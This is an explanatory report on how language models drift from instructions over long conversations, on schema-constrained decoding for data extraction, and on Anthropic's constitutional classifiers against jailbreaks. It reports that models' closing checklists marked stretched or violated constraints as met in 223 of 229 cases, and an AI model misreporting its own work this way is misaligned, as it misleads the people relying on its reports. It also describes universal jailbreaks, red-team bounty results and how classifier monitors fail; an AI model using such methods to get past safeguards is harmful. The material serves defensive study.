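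| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9 | 42.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4 | 95.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3 | 96.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4 | 96.1 |

The two judges' scores differ by only about half a point on a scale from 0 to 4. The rates differ so much because most proposals score 3 or 4, and the cutoff falls between them. An earlier version of the paper gave a range of 8% to 99%, which mixed results from the two judges. Both judges rank GPT-5.4 first, but they disagree about which model is worst.

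A score of 3 means the proposal stretched one constraint or handled it ambiguously. With Claude Opus as judge, 91% of the runs counted in the table scored 3, so few had a clear violation. With GPT-5.4 as judge, about a third did. A developer with a strict budget cap would want to count clear violations separately from stretched or ambiguous constraints.

The rates also include errors that pressure did not cause. One brief excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 1,000 in its first proposal, before any pressure, and repeated the mistake through to its last, even though it restated the limit correctly at turn 5. The run counts towards the 76.3%. GPT-5.4's average score for keeping constraints differed by only 0.01 points between conversations with pressure and single replies, so its 7.9% is a poor measure of the effect of a conversation. Llama 3.3 70B's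 average fell by 0.70 points with pressure.

The "Continue." condition separates the effect of the requests from the effect of extra turns. With the same assignment of judges, pressure lowered the average score by about 0.32 points compared with a single reply, and by about the same amount compared with six turns of "Continue." Over six turns, then, almost all of the drop came from the requests rather than the added turns. Kruthof cautions that even "Continue." invites a model to elaborate.

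Human ratings show the same pattern and suggest that the judge models missed some serious failures. Four raters, including Kruthof, checked 110 proposals. They found at least one clear violation in 2 of 26 single replies, 3 of 14 "Continue." runs and 15 of 41 pressure runs. On 486 constraints that both the raters and a judge model labelled, the raters marked 27 as violated and the judge marked none. Part of that gap may come from the models' own closing checklists, which the judge read and the raters did not see. The raters also varied in strictness. On one set of 55 proposals, the most lenient found 31 violations and the strictest found 86.

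Those checklists did not work as a safeguard. In 229 cases, a model's final checklist included a constraint that the judge found the model had stretched or violated. The model marked the constraint as met in 223 of those cases and never reported a breach.

Another model sorted DriftBench's constraints into eight types. The tested models broke or stretched prohibitions least often, at 2.5%, so DriftBench also doesn't support the idea that prohibitions are especially fragile. They broke or stretched resource limits most often, at 19.8%, though only seven constraints were of that type. A request to add a component makes it harder to stay within a budget.

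### Diluted attention, recent requests and imitation

Gamage attributes the bullet-point result to diluted attention. When a language model chooses the next token, it computes a weight for each earlier piece of text. As the conversation grows, the weight is spread over more text, so less may go to the rule. This explanation fits the finding that context length predicts failure. It also fits SEQUOR, the fifty-turn test in the previous section, where performance recovered whenever the user stated a new rule. Gamage could not observe the attention weights, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

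Dilution cannot explain every lapse. The longest DriftBench conversation filled 6.3% of the model's context window, and Flash-Lite's compliance dropped mainly at turn 2. Zhu and Yuan found that models can also recall a rule but carry it out badly. They tested six models on number, format and logic rules in longer conversations. Compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. For the number rules, it was only 79.2% at turn 50, although the models could recall all of them. All five failures on these rules involved counting something, such as words, in the reply while writing it.

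Pressure from recent requests explains DriftBench better. Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *IHDec*, measured such pressure inside small open models. They recorded the probabilities a model gave to the first token of its reply, deleted all the text from one source (the system prompt, the user or the earlier replies), and computed the probabilities again. The influence of source R is

I(R) = JSD(P(· | full input) ‖ P(· | input without R)),

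where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. They tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been through special training to put the system prompt first. In single-turn conversations where it did so, the system prompt had more influence than the user. In longer conversations, the system prompt's lead disappeared even when the reply was correct. A longer conversation contains more user text to delete, which may account for part of the change.

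Recent requests explain Gamage's results less well, because until the final summary the user in that experiment only asked the model to carry on. The third explanation, imitation, may account for what recent requests do not. A model that has used bullet points in ten replies has ten examples of doing so in its input. The same effect helps a commission rule, since every "STATUS:" in the history is an example of compliance. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate imitation from dilution. The edited histories in the previous section could separate them, and in those tests earlier lapses lowered later compliance.

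Other experiments suggest that models do imitate their earlier replies, but unevenly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models, including larger ones, made more mistakes after seeing their own past mistakes. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations in which the user gave the task in pieces, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements changed nothing, so a few replies seem to cause most of the harm.

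Overly detailed instructions can make imitation worse. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), nine models given a light prompt did about equally well whether the conversation contained their own earlier answers or the correct ones. With an overly detailed prompt, their performance collapsed within ten turns when they saw their own answers but stayed level when they saw the correct ones.

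The three causes can also work together. A request may prompt the first lapse, which then becomes an example for later replies. Compliance would then drop suddenly and stay low, as Kruthof observed in Flash-Lite. The share of its proposals with less than full marks rose from 42% at turn 1 to 79% at turn 2, then only to 87% by turn 5.

### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that this kind of levelling off is normal. In one task, a model rewrites a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points in a formal style, while the user asks for a more conversational tone and personal anecdotes. In another, the model plays a customer with a fixed goal. At each turn, the researchers measured how far the model's token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. The distance fluctuated but did not keep growing.

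They describe the process with a simple equation. If Dₜ is the distance at turn t, the average change to the next turn is

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ.

When b is negative, a large distance tends to shrink, and the distance settles at −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so −a/b is 20.4. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back.

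The negative slope is weaker evidence of a restoring force than it looks. If the distance had a constant average and varied at random from turn to turn, with nothing pulling it back, an unusually high value would still tend to come before a lower one, and the fitted slope b would be about −1. The paper's three estimates without reminders are −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. The data are good evidence against steady growth over eight turns, but they do not establish a restoring force.

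A model can also stay a stable distance from GPT-4.1 while breaking a rule in every reply. Eight turns may be too few to reveal a slow decline. Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 73% to 53%, 37%, 33%, 27% and 20% across the six conversation lengths Gamage tested. The decline slowed after turn 13 but had not stopped by turn 25.

### Repeating the rules

Rule repetition means restating a rule partway through a conversation. It is the easiest remedy and has the most evidence behind it, though less than some papers suggest. Gamage's abstract states that repeating the rules restores compliance, but none of the study's three arms tests this. The advice to repeat them at least every 7 turns for Qwen and every 10 for Mistral is based on an estimate of when compliance with the bullet-point rule falls to 50%. An application that needs 99% compliance would have to repeat the rule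 much sooner.

Zhu and Yuan tested repetition by restating the rule once after a failure and telling the model to follow it again. This fully restored compliance in about 49 of 79 cases. They also tested a more thorough method, which lists the active rules before every turn and rewrites each rule as a condition that software can check. If a reply fails the check, the model tries again up to twice. At turn 12, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate was 54.0% without help, 65.6% with a single reminder and 78.4% with the full method. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates, in the same order, were 88.0%, 92.0% and 96.0%.

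The repeated block alone recovered 62% of the lost compliance on average and used about 13% more tokens. The rest came from the checkable conditions and the retries. With everything switched on, replies took between 1.3 and 2.1 times as long, and the weakest model took longest because it needed the most retries.

Dongre and colleagues tested reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7. When the models played customers, the reminders reduced their average distance from GPT-4.1 by 6% to 12%, and a judge model's ratings rose from about 2.8 to about 3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, the estimated long-run distance fell for Llama 3.1 8B but rose slightly for the 70B version, from 14.8 to 15.7.

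The wording of a reminder seems to matter less than its presence. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared repeating a character's full description with asking the model to reflect on it. Repetition did modestly better overall, but the difference was not significant within either of the two groups of conversations. Including the rule in every input doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In an example from *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), a system that does this broke a rule about the first letter of its replies at turn 4, but was following it again at turn 10.

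Repeating a rule does harm when the rule is out of date. Zhu and Yuan had users change or withdraw a rule, then kept inserting the old version. The models obeyed the old rule in 26 of 35 cases, compared with 1 of 35 when nothing was inserted and none when the updated rule was inserted. An application whose rules can change therefore needs an accurate list of the current ones.

That list should come from outside the model, at least for small models. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B in conversations of four to eight turns in which users added, changed and withdrew rules. Asking the model to write its own list before each answer lowered the share of active rules it kept from 79% to 59%, and its lists were completely correct 0.3% of the time. In a separate test, giving the model a correct list from outside raised the share from 80% to 88%.

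The list should also leave out withdrawn rules. When the list included them under a "do not follow" heading, the model followed them 38% of the time, compared with 15% when the list contained only active rules. Varshney and Yadav supplied the correct list themselves, so software that has to work out the rules from the conversation would probably do worse.

Developers also have to limit how often reminders appear. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) sends some reminders only once per run and allows at most two about unfinished tasks, so that reminders do not turn into noise.

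A developer who runs an open model can strengthen the system prompt without adding text. The method of Liu and colleagues, IHDec, looks for cases where a source with less authority L has more influence than one with more authority H. It then raises or lowers the score of each possible next token in proportion to

log [P(token | input without L) / P(token | input without H)],

which favours tokens that H makes more likely. In multi-turn conversations where the user contradicted the system prompt, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 31% to 51%. Merely telling that model, in the system prompt, how to rank its instructions lowered accuracy to 13%. IHDec needs several probability calculations for each token, and it still fails in about half of these conflicts. It also made Qwen3-8B somewhat worse when there was no conflict, with accuracy falling from 85% to 80%.

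### Checkpoints and fresh starts

The checkpoints in DriftBench had mixed results. They lowered the "knows but violates" rate from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93% to 92% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 76% to 72% for Flash-Lite. The rate stayed at 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 as judge, it fell from 99% to 87%, and was 55% among the 20 runs whose final reply had not hit the output limit. Human raters found a clear violation in 10 of 28 checkpointed runs, about the same share as in runs with pressure alone.

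These results make sense if the models could already recall the brief. Going over it again adds little information, and the next request renews the pressure. Kruthof also had a second model name the broken constraints after each of the first five turns. This clearly helped only Flash-Lite, whose rate fell by 26 points. With one run per brief, the test could have missed smaller effects.

A more drastic remedy is to collect all the current requirements into one message and start again. The evidence for it is indirect. Li and colleagues repeated Laban and colleagues' comparison of complete and piecemeal instructions with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In 977 of 2,989 cases, about a third, the model did clearly worse when the instruction came in pieces. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that models sometimes do better in a new session, because they otherwise build on earlier uncorrected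 mistakes.

None of these studies tested restarting a conversation partway through to restore a standing rule. A restart removes the old replies that a model might imitate and puts the rules near the latest request. It also discards anything the new brief leaves out, so the brief for a shop's assistant would need to include the order number, the completed identity check and any promises to the customer. Those facts are safer in the application's own records than in a summary by the model.

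### Giving the model one step at a time

A developer can track progress through a procedure outside the model with a state machine, a program that records which step a process has reached and which steps may follow. The application can then give the model only the instructions for the current step. *MarkovSim* (2026) uses a state machine for engineering simulations. The agent writes the operations for one step and moves on only if they pass a check.

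A search in early December 2026 found no academic study comparing how well this design and a single long prompt keep a model to a conversational procedure. The closest test is a company white paper from AAI Labs, *Towards Reliable Instruction-Following in LLM Multi-Turn Workflows* (Wanjiku, Zhurba and Yifat, 2026). Researchers played customers in 216 scripted sales calls with three models. The agent had to introduce itself, find the decision-maker, ask about needs, make its pitch and arrange a meeting, in that order.

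They compared four designs. The first puts everything in one prompt. In the second, another model watches the call and sends corrections. In the third, another model chooses the current stage, and the application adds the instructions for that stage. The fourth is the state machine itself, in which a model extracts facts from the call and fixed rules choose the stage. A judge model scored each call from 0 to 1 on how well it followed the procedure. The table gives the average scores for GPT-5.1 by prompt length in characters.

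| Design | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Observer that sends corrections | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Model chooses the stage | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Fixed rules choose the stage | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Having a model choose the stage gave the best score at every length. The state machine averaged 0.80 and the single prompt 0.79, but the single prompt did better at 20,000 characters. Each figure comes from only six calls. The first two designs ran as voice calls and the last two as text chats, so some of the difference may come from the medium.

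The outside controls brought new failures. An observer's correction could arrive too late, or a model could extract the wrong fact or pick the wrong stage, and the agent then sounded robotic or lost track of the conversation. Fixed rules choose the correct stage only if the facts they receive are correct. For a step such as an identity check, the application can take the fact from its own login system instead of relying on a model to infer it. Even then, the state machine controls only the model's instructions, so the model can still request a refund too early unless a separate check blocks the tool call.

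## Data extraction: forcing output into a valid format

Format is the only one of the four kinds of requirement that software can fully enforce while the model is still writing. Suppose an insurer receives claims as letters, emails and scanned forms, and wants a language model to turn each one into a record for its payment software. Every record needs a claim number, an incident date, an amount and a decision. If the model opens with a friendly sentence or writes the amount in words, the payment software cannot read the record.

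The insurer has two ways to prevent this, and many systems need both. At each step of generation, constrained decoding removes every token that would break the required format. A program can also check the finished record and prompt the model again if it finds a fault.

### From a schema to a list of allowed tokens

The developer starts with a schema, which lists the fields and the values each may hold. Most systems use JSON, a text format that puts named fields inside curly brackets, and JSON Schema, a standard language for describing JSON records. The insurer's schema requires the four fields and limits "decision" to "approve", "deny" or "refer". A claim marked "refer" goes to a human assessor.

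Software called a grammar engine turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text. One rule might define a record as an opening bracket, four fields in a fixed order and a closing bracket. Another might define a decision as one of three words in quotation marks. The engine then turns the grammar into an automaton, a simple machine whose current state tracks how far the text has progressed. At the value of "decision", for example, the state allows only the three words. If records can contain other records, the automaton also needs a stack, a memory of which brackets are still open. The engine Outlines uses an automaton without a stack, while XGrammar's has one.

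At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The engine sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity, so its probability becomes zero. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. In the notation of Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, the new probability of an allowed token is

P_C(token) = P(token) / Z,

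where Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens before masking. Once the software has picked a token, the automaton moves to its next state.

Testing the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *XGrammar-2* that XGrammar avoids most of this work by deciding in advance which tokens each state accepts or rejects. During generation, it only has to check the few tokens whose validity depends on the earlier text.

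### How a doubtful claim becomes an approval

Suppose a claimant reports water damage without explaining whether a pipe burst or the owner left a tap running. When the model reaches the decision field, it gives "maybe" the highest score. For simplicity, assume each word is one token and no other tokens have any probability. A word's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of those powers for all the words.

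| Word | Score | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| maybe | 3 | 64.4% | 0% |
| approve | 2 | 23.7% | 66.5% |
| deny | 1 | 8.7% | 24.5% |
| refer | 0 | 3.2% | 9.0% |

The allowed words together had 35.6% of the probability, so Z is 0.356 and masking multiplies each of their probabilities by about 2.8. If the software picks the most probable word, it writes "approve". The record is valid, but it doesn't show the model's uncertainty. An assessor would probably want to see this claim, but masking keeps the allowed words in the same order, so "refer" is still the least probable of them.

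The developer can reduce this risk by adding "unclear" to the allowed values and sending claims marked that way to an assessor. Software with access to the probabilities could also store Z for the decision field, since a low Z means that the model gave most of the probability to answers outside the schema.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking a final answer cannot lower the chance of getting it right, provided that the schema allows the correct answer and that the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. Masking divides the correct answer's original probability by Z at each step. Since Z is never more than 1, the result cannot be smaller than the original.

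In the example, the effect of masking depends heavily on the second condition. If the insurer should approve the claim, masking raises the chance of the right answer from 24% to 67%. If the right answer is that the letter contains too little information, masking lowers that chance to zero. The theorem also treats all wrong answers alike, although some are worse for the insurer than others. "Maybe" stops the payment software and gets somebody's attention, whereas a wrong "approve" pays out money. If the insurer should deny the claim, masking raises the chance of a correct denial from 9% to 24%, but it also raises the chance of a wrongful approval from 24% to 67%.

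Masking can distort numbers too. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical model about to write "89,000" in a field that forbids commas. With the comma blocked, the model might write the wrong number of zeros, producing "890000". On an insurance claim, the record would still be valid, but the insurer would pay ten times too much.

### Checking the finished record and asking again

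The other approach leaves generation unconstrained and validates the result. Guardrails AI, a software library, lets the developer choose what happens when a check fails. The library can prompt the model again with the error message included, replace the faulty value, leave out the field, or return nothing. The num_reasks setting limits the number of retries. Automatic replacement suits a date in the wrong order, but a missing amount requires a person or a second reading of the letter.

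Each retry adds a model call. To measure how often retries happen in practice, Amit Verma ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a three-step process that extracted facts and answered questions, with the schema in the prompt and up to three retries per step (*Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, 2026). Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28%) failed validation. On one set of questions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts per run, close to the minimum of three, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96, so retries more than doubled its number of calls.

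The error message may not list every fault. The most common failure was a record wrapped in the marks that format text as code. Removing the marks made only 48% of those 681 outputs valid. The rest had other faults, mostly text that was too long, which were not listed in the first error message, so a retry could fix the wrapping and then fail on length.

It is unclear whether the model should see the error. In the interactive tasks of *Failing to Explore* (2026), retrying without showing the error worked better than returning an error message, because models often repeated the invalid request after seeing what was wrong with it. Those errors were invalid moves in a search task, so the result may not apply to errors such as a badly formatted date.

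Retries can also run out. If attempts failed independently at the 28% rate, all four would fail for about 0.6% of records. The true rate could well be higher, because a claim that is hard to fit into the schema on one attempt will probably be hard on the next. The insurer should send claims that fail all four attempts to an assessor rather than fill in a default decision.

Validation remains useful even with constrained decoding. A program can check that the approved amount does not exceed the claimed amount, that the incident came before the claim, and that the claim number exists in the insurer's database. As Amit Verma points out, JSON Schema cannot express agreement between fields, so an engine that works from the schema cannot enforce it during generation.

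### Support for real schemas

A grammar engine can enforce a schema only if it supports the features the schema uses. Geng and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 real schemas and tested six engines. The table gives the percentage of schemas that each engine accepted and for which the model produced a valid record.

| Engine | Function calls | 10–30 fields | 30–100 fields | 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
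| None | 90 | 65 | 38 | 13 |
| Guidance | 96 | 86 | 69 | 41 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 79 | 52 | 28 |
| Outlines | 95 | 59 | 29 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 29 | 12 | 9 |

The OpenAI row uses OpenAI's own model and the others use Llama 3.2 1B, so they are only loosely comparable. OpenAI's figures are low mostly because it rejected schemas. When it accepted one, the output was valid at least 92% of the time in these four groups. Outlines did worse than using no engine on the larger schemas, mainly because it exceeded a 40-second limit.

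An engine that accepts a schema but enforces only part of it is more dangerous than one that rejects the schema, because the developer finds out about a rejection before release. In a separate official test suite with 45 categories of schema features, XGrammar allowed some invalid records in 38 categories and Guidance did so in one.

These results date from January 2025, and the engines have changed since. Very large schemas were still a problem a year later. In *ExtractBench* (2026), no frontier model tested produced a single valid record for a financial reporting schema with 369 fields. The insurer's schema is easier because it has only four fields.

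### Speed

Constrained decoding used to be noticeably slow. In the 2025 tests, Outlines typically took three to eight seconds to prepare a schema and then took two to three times as long per token as the model alone. Guidance took about half as long per token as the model alone, because it inserts text that the schema fully determines, such as field names, without running the model.

Newer engines have removed most of the delay for ordinary schemas. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) reports preparation times of 4 to 8 milliseconds for XGrammar and average times of 2.0 to 4.9 seconds for Outlines. XGrammar-2 is designed for agents whose available tools change between requests. It prepares their grammars in about 10 milliseconds, while its predecessor took more than a second, and total response time stays within 6% of unconstrained generation.

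The slowdown can be greater on a busy server. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Luv Verma (not the author of the retry study) found that a JSON constraint reduced output per second by 5% to 21% with 8 or 32 simultaneous requests. Complex grammars, such as those for programming languages, can slow generation far more. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) reports that XGrammar-2 made generation seven to nine times slower on one such task, and that a new method reduced the slowdown to about 1.3 times.

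### Does a required format make answers worse?

Studies disagree about whether requiring a format makes answers less accurate, and about which part of the process is responsible. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Six open-weight models answered science, mathematics and logic questions correctly 61.5% of the time in free text. Accuracy fell to 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and to 55.7% when an engine also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format without enforcement.

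Luv Verma found the opposite pattern on school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON slightly helped two of three models, but enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Geng and colleagues had tested Llama 3.1 8B on problems from the same collection, and every engine improved its accuracy. XGrammar raised it from 80.1% to 83.7%.

Whether the model has room to reason before answering may explain much of this disagreement. Geng and colleagues used a schema with a reasoning field before the answer. A model that is only asked for JSON can write out its reasoning first, but a grammar that applies from the first token may prevent that. Luv Verma did not vary the schema, so this explanation is untested for the 25-point loss. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven models with and without constraints, keeping the prompt and format the same. Accuracy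 was generally as good or better with constraints, especially when they also ruled out impossible answers, which fits this explanation.

Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer freely and then put the answer into the required format in a second call. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. To use fewer tokens, the insurer could instead put a "reasons" field before "decision", so that the model writes its reasons before it chooses.

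A developer should still test the exact combination of model and format. GPT-5.4-nano handled enforced JSON well, but enforcing XML cut its accuracy in mathematics by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem.

### Valid records with wrong values

The guarantee covers only the form of a record, and many valid records are wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* by Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 models extracted facts from the text of articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4 ranked first overall. Its output matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of the values were exactly right, and 46.9% of the records had no errors. The scoring counts "United States" as wrong where the reference answer is "American", but such strictness is appropriate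 for a claim number or an amount.

Constrained decoding corrects some values. Chavan tested five small models on 14 tasks. Without constraints, four of the models produced one to three invalid records each. With constraints, every record was valid. Two models had written receipt prices as text instead of numbers, and the constraint fixed the format, so those values were scored as correct.

Missing content is harder to fix. One of Chavan's tasks required both a web search and an email, but the schema required only one action. With or without constraints, the smallest model requested the search but never the email. Another model included an email whose body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." and got full marks because the scoring checked only that the required parts were present. An insurer would have the same problem if a customer claimed for three damaged items and the schema accepted a list of one.

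A required field can force the model to invent a value. If the letter gives no incident date but the schema requires one, masking prevents the model from leaving the field empty. The schema should allow "not stated" wherever a document may lack the information.

The method also cannot test whether an action is wise. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes using constrained decoding to enforce policies on agents, with medical dosing as an example. Sharma concedes that a harmful action in the correct form would still run, and that the audit log would record it as compliant. A grammar can block a dose above a fixed limit, but it cannot ensure that a permitted dose suits the patient.

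### Cut-off replies and refusals

OpenAI introduced its version of constrained decoding in August 2024. Its earlier JSON mode ensured valid JSON but not a match with the developer's schema. The new version guarantees that match, but according to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, only if the model does not refuse and nothing interrupts the reply.

A limit on output length is the most common reason a record is cut off. At every step, the engine ensures only that the text so far could become a valid record. If the output reaches the limit before the closing bracket, the payment software receives an incomplete record. Models that reason before answering can use up the limit before they start the answer. In *GPT-5 mini returns incomplete response*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes this happening with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

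An engine can prepare for the length limit so that a record closes before reaching it. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) reports that, under tight limits, 90 of 90 outputs were valid with a rule for this, compared with 3 of 90 without it. A record that closes in time may still be missing content, so a generous limit is safer.

The model might refuse to process a claim that describes an assault in detail, and a refusal written as an ordinary sentence does not fit the schema. OpenAI returns refusals in a separate field that software can detect. If an engine masks every token outside the schema, the model cannot refuse and may fill in a decision instead. The insurer's software should check for a refusal or an interrupted reply before it reads the record. It can retry an interrupted reply with a higher output limit and should send a refused claim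 to an assessor.

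## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers: screening inputs and outputs

A grammar can enforce only the form of a model's output. Whether an answer about chemistry would help somebody make a weapon depends on its meaning, so checking for this requires a classifier. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed accounts of the classifiers that keep Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs far less compute.

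Claude's training leads it to refuse many dangerous requests. The classifiers are mainly a defence against jailbreaks, which are inputs that people write to get around that training. Sharma and colleagues worry most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly every question in a field. These matter because making a weapon takes many steps, and somebody without expertise would need detailed, correct help with most of them.

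### From written rules to a classifier

The process starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The one for chemical weapons has a forbidden part, which covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and a permitted part, which covers topics such as common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. The permitted part also includes crimes such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier should ignore them.

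A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers for every category in both parts. A filter removes accidental refusals, and software produces more examples by translating the text, paraphrasing it and rewriting it in the style of known jailbreaks. The team adds harmless messages from contractors and trains a language model to tell harmful text from harmless text. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, so the team can generate new ones and retrain the model when it changes a rule.

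Including examples from the constitution's permitted part in the training data improved robustness to attacks by over 40%, probably because the team sets the threshold by limiting false alarms. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to stay within that limit, so it misses more attacks.

The original design has two classifiers. The input classifier receives a short template containing the user's input and the question of whether that input is harmful. The score is the probability of the answer "harmful". The output classifier has to work differently because chat applications display a reply while the model is still writing it.

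### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the software stops the reply. It cannot take back a decision to stop, so what counts in use is the highest estimate so far. Sharma and colleagues introduced this into the training gradually. The score they trained at token t was

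pₜ = (1 − ω)sₜ + ω max(s₁, …, sₜ),

where sₜ is the estimate at that token and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At the start, the classifier learns from every token, which keeps training stable. By the end, the score matches the way the application uses it.

Checking every token creates many chances for a false alarm. Replies in a sample of Claude's traffic averaged 607 tokens. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of wrongly triggering the classifier, about 6% of harmless replies of that length would stop partway. Neighbouring scores are not independent, so the real share would be lower, but one stray high score is enough to cut off a reply. The 2026 system therefore uses a running average of recent scores.

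The opposite risk is that the classifier stops a reply too late. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of them, but in 117 cases (1.2% of the total) the user would already have seen harmful text. The software around the classifier also needs testing, because in an early trial a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

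### Tests of the original design

The two best-known results from 2025 come from different systems. One withstood thousands of hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, and the other raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with a reward of up to $15,000 for success. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (the lower bound of the 90% confidence interval is 3,242). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

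A later version covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. In 5,000 ordinary conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. It required 23.7% more computation. To test its protection, software combined known and new jailbreak techniques into thousands of attacks. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

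In a public demonstration in February 2025, participants tried to jailbreak a system whose classifiers screened for chemical-weapons content. Anthropic's web article *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the 339 participants who passed at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The attackers had the advantage of immediate automatic grading and of classifiers that Anthropic left unchanged all week.

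Attack success rates are hard to interpret without knowing which attacks were tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers let through 86% of the automated attacks, but an earlier release of the same model let through about 14% of a sample of prompts written by the prototype's human testers. On that sample, an input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

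The prototype did leak some harmful information, but Sharma and colleagues use a simple probability model to argue that partial leaks are much less dangerous than full access. Suppose a weapon takes 50 steps, and an attacker completes each step with probability 0.95 given full detail and 0.5 given half the detail. With an unguarded language model, the chance of completing all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. The best tester's results suggest full detail on 60% of steps and half on the rest, which makes the average chance per step 0.77 and the chance of completing all 50 about two in a million. The size of this reduction depends on assuming that steps are independent and that attackers get only one try at each, though Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker who failed at a step could ask again.

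### Judging the whole exchange at lower cost

A reply can look harmless by itself but be harmful as an answer to a particular question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the conversation before it. This took about 50% more computation than the separate classifiers, because a larger model now had to process every reply.

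They reduced the added computation with a cascade, in which a check that needs little compute screens everything and a more demanding one screens only the suspect cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to 2001 work on detecting objects in images, where a first step that needed little compute discarded most of the candidates.

The cheap check in Anthropic's final system is a linear probe. As Claude processes each token, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

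zₜ = w · aₜ + b,

where aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w holds the weights and b is a constant. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

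Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the opening of a harmful reply is often harmless, so ordinary training would teach the probe to treat such openings as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token in proportion to e raised to its averaged score. This gives little weight to tokens that the probe already scores as harmless and heavy weight to confident false alarms in harmless exchanges.

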